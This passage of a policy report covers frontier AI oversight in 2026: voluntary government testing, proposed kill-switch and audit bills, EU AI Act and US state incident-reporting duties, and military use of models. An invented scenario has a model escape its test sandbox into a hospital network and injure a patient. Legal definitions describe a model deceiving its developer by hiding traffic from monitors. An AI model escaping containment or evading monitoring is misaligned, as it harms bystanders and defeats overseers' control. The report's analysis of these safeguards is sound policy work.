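Others think the government has too little power over releases. A developer can skip both reviews, or take part and ignore the findings. Companies can also limit what outside evaluators see, or stop using them. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, says this matters more as models improve. She told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee, and that it is becoming more difficult to understand why models act as they do. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asks what government testing is for if companies hire their own evaluators.

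The best answer to Koepke is that government testers have classified knowledge and aren't paid by the developer. But these advantages only help if the developer submits the model and officials can act on a bad result.

Supporters of the voluntary approach can point to Astra, which OpenAI submitted without being legally required to. Companies have reasons to cooperate, since officials may find flaws they missed, and large developers want government contracts. Voluntary arrangements can also change as quickly as the models do. They work worst when a company is confident in its own judgement and a delay would be expensive, which is probably when an outside check is most useful.

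The Fable case supports both complaints. Officials wanted Anthropic to wait, but the voluntary process gave them no way to require it. They then used an export law that Congress had not written for this purpose, without a public standard or a hearing. A statute that gave the government a limited power to delay a model and let the company contest the delay would address much of what each side dislikes.

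### Proposed repairs

The Federation of American Scientists proposes two changes that keep the review voluntary and the benchmark classified. First, the Pentagon would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. They have secure facilities and cleared staff, and restrictions on outside work keep them financially independent of the developers. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. Second, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

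The criteria would take little effort to write and would help organisations that lack contacts in Washington. The assessors would be a smaller improvement. They would be independent of developers but would rely on contracts from the Pentagon, which the NSA is part of. They could catch technical mistakes, but might hesitate to say that the NSA had set the threshold in the wrong place. The extra step would also take time, and the review lasts only 30 days.

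Other proposals would require Congress to act. The Center for American Progress wants any restriction on a model to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overturn the restriction. Several bills would create an explicit power to stop a model. The table compares three proposals with what happened in June.

| Measure | Who could stop a model | Grounds |
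|---|---|---|
| Export order of June 2026 | Commerce Secretary, by letter | National security, through control of foreign access |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary, by shutdown order | Certain catastrophic incidents caused by an AI system |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable and imminent risk above set limits on casualties or damage |

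Republican Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in June, and it has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring. The bill would require independent audits and incident reports. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu, would require companies to keep the technical means to shut their systems down. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) covered its launch in July.

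Anthropic's draft gives officials the least freedom. Independent evaluators would regularly examine developers and their models. If they found an immediate danger, they would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the evaluation. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. No agency could suspend a model by itself, according to Mehr News, an Iranian outlet relaying reports by Reuters and Politico.

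If that draft had been law in June, the Commerce Department would have had to show a judge that the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards created an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic would have seen at least some of the evidence and could have answered it. The department might well have lost, because a possible way around a cyber safeguard doesn't by itself show an imminent risk of harm on that scale. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could have acted before any court review, but would still have had to find an imminent catastrophic risk.

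American judges can grant a temporary order within a day when the danger is urgent, and they can examine classified evidence in private. People who worry most about fast-moving attacks may still prefer an emergency order because a court hearing takes time. A workable compromise would let the Secretary suspend a model for a few days and require a judge's approval for any longer suspension.

Three other proposals would go further. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would set up a process, led by NIST, to test and verify models, and would ban software made to bypass their safety controls. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a draft by Senate negotiators would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced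 AI development until a new federal agency exists.

Support for some kind of law is broad but unorganised. In September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By December, lawmakers still hadn't agreed which core ideas a final law should include or whether it should override state rules.

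Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only weaker state laws, and that Obernolte has not yet accepted her changes. His support could matter because overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators even if every Democrat voted for the bill.

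## Meeting binding duties and reporting incidents

A developer can decline both American reviews, but it can't opt out of the European Union's AI Act or the American state laws. Under the AI Act, it has to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before releasing it. The state laws mostly require it to publish its own safety rules, follow them and report certain accidents.

### What the European Union requires

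Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to test their models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. Providers must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Act describes them only briefly. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains them in detail.

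The code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act and must show the AI Office that it meets them in another way.

For CBRN attacks and large-scale cyberattacks, two of the risks that signatories must always assess, the company:

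1. writes scenarios of how the harm could happen
2. gathers background evidence, such as past incidents and the abilities of competing models, and tests its own model
3. estimates the probability and severity of the harm, in figures or in words such as "moderate"
4. compares the result with risk tiers it has already defined, adding a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail
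5. goes ahead only if it finds both that risk and the overall risk acceptable

The code accepts proxy tests in place of classified material, which matters most for nuclear weapons.

If a risk is unacceptable, the company has to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. None of the state laws has a comparable rule. But each company defines its own tiers, so a company with a high tolerance for risk could still approve a dangerous model.

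The company explains its decision in a *model report*, which the AI Office must receive by the time the model goes on the market. The report includes:

- why the company considers the risks acceptable, and what would undermine that conclusion
- the relevant test results, how the testers got the best performance from the model, and how people scored on the same tests
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test
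- the safeguards and their limitations, and which thieves the security measures are meant to stop
- any available reports from outside evaluators
- how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months

Five samples can reveal a common fault but will usually miss a rare one. If the company had marked 20% of the answers wrongly, there would be a 67% chance that the five samples included at least one error. If it had marked 2% wrongly, the chance would be about 10%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should when a decision depends on a narrow margin.

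If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days late. A company must normally update the report on its most capable models at least every six months. If it deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

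### What the American states require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve CBRN weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or crimes, or a model that evades control. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

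A large developer has to publish a framework that explains how it sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators and secures its unreleased models. The law doesn't set the thresholds, but it requires the developer to follow its framework. The developer can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore raise a threshold shortly before a release and explain why afterwards.

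A large developer must also publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using models internally.

New York's RAISE Act repeats most of these duties. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the act, also requires large developers to file a statement identifying their main owners and contacts, and to pay a share of the cost of a new oversight office. That office can write further reporting rules, so New York's requirements may soon go beyond California's.

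| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
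| Deadline for imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The source for the Illinois penalties is a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) puts the start of both transparency reporting and audits in 2028. But the clause that requires a report for each new model has no start date of its own, so it is safer to publish these reports from January 2027.

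The most distinctive state requirement is the yearly audit in the law passed by the Illinois General Assembly. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see the unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. However, the auditor checks whether the developer has met its transparency duties and followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass the audit and still release a dangerous model.

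California took up auditing separately in 2026, in two bills, AB 1405 and SB 813. Early versions of AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. SB 813 began as a plan for state-approved private bodies to certify models, with some legal protection for developers that took part. Neither early version would have required frontier developers to hire an auditor. Legislators revised both bills, so developers need to check the final texts.

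### One incident under every deadline

In this invented case, a large Californian company is testing the cyber capabilities of an unreleased model. The company has signed the EU code, and all three state laws apply to the model. At 10:00 on Wednesday 3 March 2027, staff discover that the model has left its isolated environment and entered the network of a hospital in New York. They stop the test. As far as they know, nobody has been hurt.

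At this point, probably only a European deadline has started. The code gives a signatory five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, with no exception for tests or for harm outside Europe. The company could object that the Act's definition of a serious incident covers harm to people, property, fundamental rights and critical infrastructure, but not a breach by itself. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. Reporting is still safer, since under the code a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

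The state deadlines apply only to a *critical safety incident*, which all three states define almost identically as one of the following:

- someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

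A break-in that hurts nobody probably doesn't qualify unless the model also deceived the company. For example, the last definition might apply if the model had hidden its traffic from the monitors. Deception during a test counts unless the developer designed the test to provoke deception, and this test was about hacking.

At 14:00 on Thursday 4 March, the hospital tells the company that a patient was injured when a monitoring system failed, and that other patients are in immediate danger. The company has good reason to believe that its model caused the failure. On Tuesday 9 March, its investigators confirm this.

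| Deadline | What triggers it | Starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, if the hospital suffers it | Wednesday 3 March | Friday 5 March |
| EU, 5 days | The break-in | Wednesday 3 March | Monday 8 March |
| EU, 10 days | A death, if a patient dies | Wednesday 3 March | Saturday 13 March |
| EU, 15 days | Serious harm to the patient's health | Wednesday 3 March | Thursday 18 March |
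| All three states, 24 hours | Imminent danger to other patients | Thursday 4 March, 14:00 | Friday 5 March, 14:00 |
| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | Reasonable belief that the model injured someone | Thursday 4 March, 14:00 | Sunday 7 March, 14:00 |
| California, 15 days | Discovery of the incident | Thursday 4 March or Tuesday 9 March | Friday 19 March or Wednesday 24 March |

California has two possible dates because its deadline runs from "discovering" the incident. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) interprets this as requiring a report only after an incident has definitely happened. On that reading, the California report could arrive 17 days after the New York one. Counsel Stack's copy of the codified law has the same deadlines as the original act.

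The European deadlines run from the day the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. If the harm later gets worse, the company may have little or no time left to report it. If the injured patient died on 12 March, the company would have one day left to report the death, and if the patient died on 20 March, the deadline would have passed a week earlier. A regulator would presumably count from the day the company learned of the death, but the code doesn't specify this. The company can avoid the problem by reporting on 5 March and updating the report later.

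The reports also differ in how much they must contain:

| Report | Required contents |
|---|---|
| First EU report | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, the model involved, available evidence of its role, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities |
| Later EU reports | The same, plus the root cause, the model's relevant inputs and outputs, any safeguards that failed, and related patterns found by monitoring |
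| California and New York | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use |
| Illinois | Date, why the incident qualifies, and a short plain description; the state's reporting system must also cover internal use |
| 24-hour notice in any of the three states | The laws don't specify |

The company sends the 24-hour notice to a suitable law enforcement or public safety agency. In the first European report, it can note which facts are still missing. If it files that report on 5 March, it must send an update by 2 April. If it resolves the incident on 16 April, the final report is due by 15 June. The states let the company amend its reports but don't require a final report.

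Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025) describes a form that follows the code's list. The form is useful because the European Commission's (2025) more detailed draft guidance on serious incidents covers high-risk AI systems, not this duty. A company could fill in the European form first and use it to write the shorter state reports.

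None of these incident clauses requires the company to tell the hospital, but it should do so first, because the hospital may be able to protect its patients by disconnecting the affected systems.

### What the rules miss

Because the states define incidents narrowly, they may not hear about serious warnings. Models attacked outside systems during tests in July 2026, but nobody is known to have suffered physical harm, so California's law probably didn't require a report unless deception was involved. The EU code covers such breaches more clearly. It also calls for signatories to take near misses into account when they reassess a model, but sets no deadline for reporting them.

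An argument for the narrow definition is that a state office that received a report of every failed safeguard might overlook the important ones. A separate, shorter report for any unauthorised access to an outside system would add little work, and with one, officials would have learned of the hospital break-in a day before anyone learned of the injury.

Findings from government testers can also remain unpublished. In California, a large developer must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but not everything they found. All three states allow redactions for national security. Even the AI Office may receive a redacted model report if American secrecy law requires the redactions. If CAISI found that a model gave dangerous help with a weapon, the public might learn only that CAISI had tested the model.

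But the company couldn't safely claim that such a model posed little risk. The state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A finding the company had kept secret could become evidence that it knew its claim was false or misleading.

Models that stay inside a company get less scrutiny than released ones. The states require a public report only when a developer makes a model available to others, and the EU requires its model report when the model goes on the market. A company could therefore use a very capable model for months to write code or do research without publishing an assessment. California officials would get summaries of any assessments of the model's internal use, but the state's public records law exempts those summaries from disclosure.

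Employees may be the best source of information in such a case. California protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. An engineer outside that group who notices a problem has less protection under this law, although California's general whistleblower law may help.

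Enforcement against smaller developers is another gap. In California and New York, any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, but the penalty clauses apply only to large ones. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could break the reporting rule without facing a fine under these acts.

### Whether federal law overrides the states

As of December 2026, Congress has not overridden these state acts. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. But a president can't cancel a state law by executive order, and no court appears to have blocked any of the three acts. Developers should keep complying unless a court or Congress intervenes.

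People who want one national law argue that companies shouldn't have to track 50 sets of rules. That argument is stronger for AI regulation in general than for these acts, because MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the acts' definitions and requirements nearly identical. MultiState reports that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". When Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said that Congress and the President should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to the Springfield Business Journal.

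The states have also prepared for federal incident rules. Each can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict as its own reporting rules, and let developers follow that instead. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal standard that also required independent audits. A developer that chose the federal standard and then failed to meet it would break state law. A voluntary federal guideline could therefore become binding, but neither Order 14409 nor CAISI's announced agreements include a public deadline for reporting incidents.

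### Enforcement so far

No regulator appears to have announced a penalty under the AI Act's rules for frontier models or under SB 53. This is weak evidence that companies are complying, because the Commission has had its powers for only four months and the New York and Illinois laws haven't taken effect.

The best-known accusation concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 and treated as High in cyber capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. The dispute shows why companies need to word their frameworks precisely, since vague wording can now lead to a lawsuit by the state.

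Only California's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, and the maximum of $1 million per violation is small for a company with billions in revenue. Such a company might worry more about the publicity and the documents disclosed in a lawsuit. The Commission's power to restrict a model is a much stronger deterrent, because the company could lose its European sales.

California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed from 1 January 2027. New York's summaries will follow from 2028 and Illinois's from 2029. The summaries will contain only anonymous, aggregate information, so readers may learn how many incidents occurred but not which companies were responsible.

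### The channel between the United States and China

An incident can also become a diplomatic problem. If the model had entered a hospital in Shanghai, Chinese officials might have suspected an American intelligence agency of being responsible. In September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for the two governments to discuss AI incidents, along with a wider dialogue on AI.

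The channel could help keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but only if each believes the other. A government might also hesitate to report an incident that revealed what its companies' models can do. Neither government appears to have published a definition of an incident, a deadline for reporting one or a list of what a report should contain.

The announcement did not require developers to report through the channel. California officials may pass incident reports to the federal government, but they might not receive one for 15 days. A company whose model has entered a Chinese network should contact federal officials immediately, so that they can explain what happened before the Chinese government decides how to respond.

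## Using these capabilities inside government

Governments test models for dangerous abilities partly because they want to use those abilities themselves. The main official uses are detecting disease outbreaks and secret weapons programmes, repairing software, and carrying out cyber operations. American public guidance is most detailed on repairing software and has very little on attacking it.

| Use | What public guidance permits | What it restricts | What it leaves unsaid |
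|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting outbreaks and weapons programmes | Faster use of AI across intelligence work | Unlawful surveillance and breaches of privacy law | How far officials may rely on a model's finding before they act |
| Finding and repairing software flaws | More AI-enabled defence, and AI-written code at the Pentagon | Changes to security-critical Pentagon code without human approval | Who pays for repairs outside government |
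| Cyber operations | Faster use of AI in warfare generally | Breaches of existing law and the chain of command | Whether a model may choose a target or attack without a person's approval |

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to use AI to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. A model could search trade records and satellite images for signs of a hidden programme. But vaccine factories and weapons programmes can use much of the same equipment, so a match would be a reason to investigate but would not prove a violation.

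Outbreak detection has the same false-alarm problem as Anthropic's nuclear classifier. If a model checked hospital records from 3,000 counties and wrongly flagged one in a thousand each day, people would have to investigate about 1,100 false alarms a year.

The Pentagon's chief information officer issued rules for developing software with AI that took effect on 8 September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified and review it as strictly as human-written code. A person must approve any change to functions critical to security or safety. Developers may put non-public code only into AI services that run on the department's own systems and have its approval.

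The American rules for approving offensive cyber operations are mostly classified. Britain's National Cyber Force has published general principles for its operations, but no detailed rules on what a model may do alone. The EU's AI Act doesn't provide such rules either, because it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

### The 2024 framework

The most specific public limits on these uses came with Memorandum 25 in October 2024, in a document called the Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security. It prohibited some uses and attached conditions to others. Among other things, agencies could not use AI to:

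- track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech
- infer a person's religion, ethnicity or politics from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff
- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output without adequately warning the reader
- remove the human from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons

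An agency could put AI to *high-impact uses* if it made extra checks. These uses included work on sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that someone could unintentionally turn into a weapon. They also included building malicious software that AI could rewrite without human oversight, if this might accidentally disrupt important infrastructure. The agency had to assess the benefits and risks, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and monitor the results, but its chief AI officer could waive some of these checks.

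### What NSPM-11 put in its place

NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), has four pillars. *Adoption* means giving national security staff the most advanced models without delay. *Adaptation* means adjusting commercial or open-source models to official needs and buying from several suppliers. *Assurance* means making sure systems are reliable, secure and under control. *Accountability* means that commanders and agency heads are responsible for lawful use.

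| Subject | 2024 framework | Public text of NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear decisions | A human had to stay involved | No mention |
| Surveillance | Bans on several named practices | A ban on unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Civilian casualty estimates | Specific testing and trained oversight | General testing and command responsibility |
| Risky cyber and CBRN work | Named as high-impact, with required checks | Not named |
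| A supplier's power over a system | No comparable rule | No supplier may be able to disable it |

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons policy, sees more continuity than change between the two administrations' policies. That is fair of the principles, since both make people responsible for what AI systems do. It is less true of the detailed prohibitions, which gave an official or an inspector general something definite to check. Nguyen and Horowitz also question how well the new policy will work in practice, and Horowitz doubts that people will trust this White House to enforce its accountability rules.

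The memorandum left much of the detail to later documents. The revised directive on autonomous weapons, a policy for governing AI in national security systems and the classified annex were due by 3 September 2026. The standard testing methods were due by 3 October.

None of these documents appears to be public as of early December. The annex and the testing methods may still have been completed, since the annex is secret and officials only had to submit the testing methods to the White House, which can decide whether to publish them. The absence of the governance policy matters more, because that policy is the closest thing to a replacement for the 2024 framework. If officials haven't issued it, agencies have been working since June with only the memorandum's general principles, existing law and their own departments' rules.

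Departmental rules can be easier to set aside than presidential ones. The Department of Homeland Security still prohibits staff from relying solely on AI output to make an arrest or deny a benefit. But its chief AI officer can now waive any requirement of the department's AI directive, including the prohibitions, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer must document the reasons for a waiver and can't waive a law or a government-wide policy.

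The Government Accountability Office questioned ten officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but the office that helps staff apply the principles had filled only three of its ten posts.

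### Autonomous weapons and the exemption for cyber

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and last revised it in 2023. The directive requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each attack. Senior officials must review and approve most proposals for fully autonomous weapons.

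The directive exempts cyber weapons, so this matters less for cyber operations than it seems. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted the exemption in the original policy, and the 2023 revision kept it. An AI agent that breaks into a power company's network may therefore not need the review that the directive normally requires for a drone that picks its own targets. The operation would still need approval under the classified rules.

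NSPM-11 now requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year. This is the directive's first fixed review schedule, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The revision is a chance to reconsider the exemption, since cyber agents can now complete long attacks alone. But outsiders may struggle to tell how well any new rule works. The department has disclosed little about how it applies the current one, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

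### Human control of nuclear weapons

A weaker form of the 2024 framework's limit on nuclear decisions remains in law. In a defence law that President Biden signed in December 2024, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A presidential memorandum can't repeal a statute, so NSPM-11 left this policy in place. However, the law sets no penalty or procedure for enforcing the policy.

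The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review contains nearly the same commitment as the 2024 framework. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar pledge in 2022. The review is a policy document that a later administration can replace without congressional approval.

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had made this commitment together. The commitment is not a treaty, and neither side can inspect the other's command system to check compliance.

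The Lima statement covers only the decision itself, while the 2024 framework also covered actions critical to informing it. Suppose an AI system wrongly reports incoming missiles and a president has ten minutes to respond. A human would still make the decision, so the Lima commitment would be met, but the president might have no independent way to check the warning. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. The broader wording does more to protect that kind of human check, which is a good reason to restore it in a public document.

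### Giving strong models to defenders

Order 14409 deals with a more ordinary use. The White House gave the Treasury 30 days, until 2 July 2026, to form a clearinghouse for software flaws with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. AI companies and infrastructure operators can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse has three jobs:

1. coordinate searches for flaws, so that teams don't duplicate or disrupt one another's work
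2. find flaws and confirm that they are real
3. decide which repairs are most urgent and help to distribute the patches

The second and third jobs may be the hardest. Some participants in Anthropic's restricted programme reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Anthropic did not publish how severe the flaws were or how many had been fixed. If each took four hours to repair, repairing them all would take 516,000 hours, or a year's work for about 250 people. Anthropic expects verification to become a bottleneck and advises managers to set aside more staff for it.

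The NSA's role creates a conflict of interest, because the agency also uses software flaws to spy on other countries. Since 2017 the government has had a published process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. Order 14409 doesn't mention that process or specify whether it applies to flaws that reach the clearinghouse. Companies might report more if the government promised to tell the software's maker about every flaw they submit.

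The order instructs CISA to help community banks, local utilities, rural hospitals, and state and local authorities get covered frontier models. But CISA's binding directives apply only to civilian federal agencies, so a hospital is offered help getting a model but has no right to one. The order's grant provision would fund people who develop AI to detect flaws, not the hospitals that have to repair them.

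By December, vetted public-sector security teams could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 through Amazon's cloud for government work. In an earlier pilot, one analyst at the contractor Booz Allen used a related model to review eight working systems in 12 days. The company says this work used to take a larger team several months. Access to such a model could help a state agency with its own security staff, but it would do much less for a private rural hospital, because the hospital is not a public-sector team and may have nobody to judge the model's findings.

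### Who sets the limits on use

The Pentagon was a customer of Anthropic before the two disagreed over who could limit the use of Anthropic's models. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude through the contractor Palantir in November 2024, according to the court's *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that it be allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to its court petition as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

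In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. His department began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it in their defence work. By September the department was close to moving all its classified AI work to other companies' models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

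Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Who must pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Disputed words | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| Ruling | Designation set aside, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld by two judges to one, 25 September 2026 |

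The difference in wording explains much of this. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic had acted without hostile intent, but held that the second law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On that reading, training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating the product. The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The California judge found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while the appeals court found an ordinary contract dispute.

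The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, as the words around it do. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that the majority's reading could reach any supplier that can push a software update or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. The government would still have to find that excluding the supplier was necessary for national security and that no milder measure was reasonably available.

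On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. The Pentagon's ban stands for now, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

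The argument for state control is that commanders need to know a system will work when they depend on it. A model defending a military network would be dangerous if it mistook the defence for an attack and refused to continue. Voters can also remove a government but not a company's executives. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the department or decline its business, but objects to a supplier reserving control over lawful military uses of a system the department relies on.

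Anthropic's argument is strongest where the law is permissive or out of date. American agencies have bought people's location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a capable model could combine such data into detailed profiles of millions of people. A promise to use AI only lawfully wouldn't necessarily prevent this. The developer also knows more than the government does about where its model is unreliable, which matters a great deal if the model is choosing whom to kill.

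Both sides accept that a company can refuse to sell, but it is less clear what the state may do in response. Cancelling the contract would have ended the department's reliance on Claude, but the designation also stopped other companies from using Claude in their defence work. The appeals court accepted the Pentagon's case for removing Claude entirely, which avoided a slow review of every system. That is a practical reason for removing Claude quickly, but a weaker reason for treating a disagreement over contract terms as a security threat.

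NSPM-11 applies part of the Pentagon's position to every supplier. Agencies must make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or block a system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

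This conflicts with some safeguards developers use for the public, such as remote filters and account bans. The developer might be unable to shut down a stolen or misused government copy, so the agency would need its own monitoring and access controls. Before delivery, a developer should list every built-in refusal and planned update in the contract and get written approval for each.

Limits written into a contract may be easier to keep than technical ones. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts forbid using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits seem close to the two that the department refused to accept from Anthropic. How close they are depends on how the contracts define the terms and who decides whether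 a use violates the limits.

OpenAI also supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official and Horowitz's co-author, wants Congress to set the limits on domestic surveillance. A law would bind every supplier and agency equally, and it would stay in force if the president or the contractor changed.
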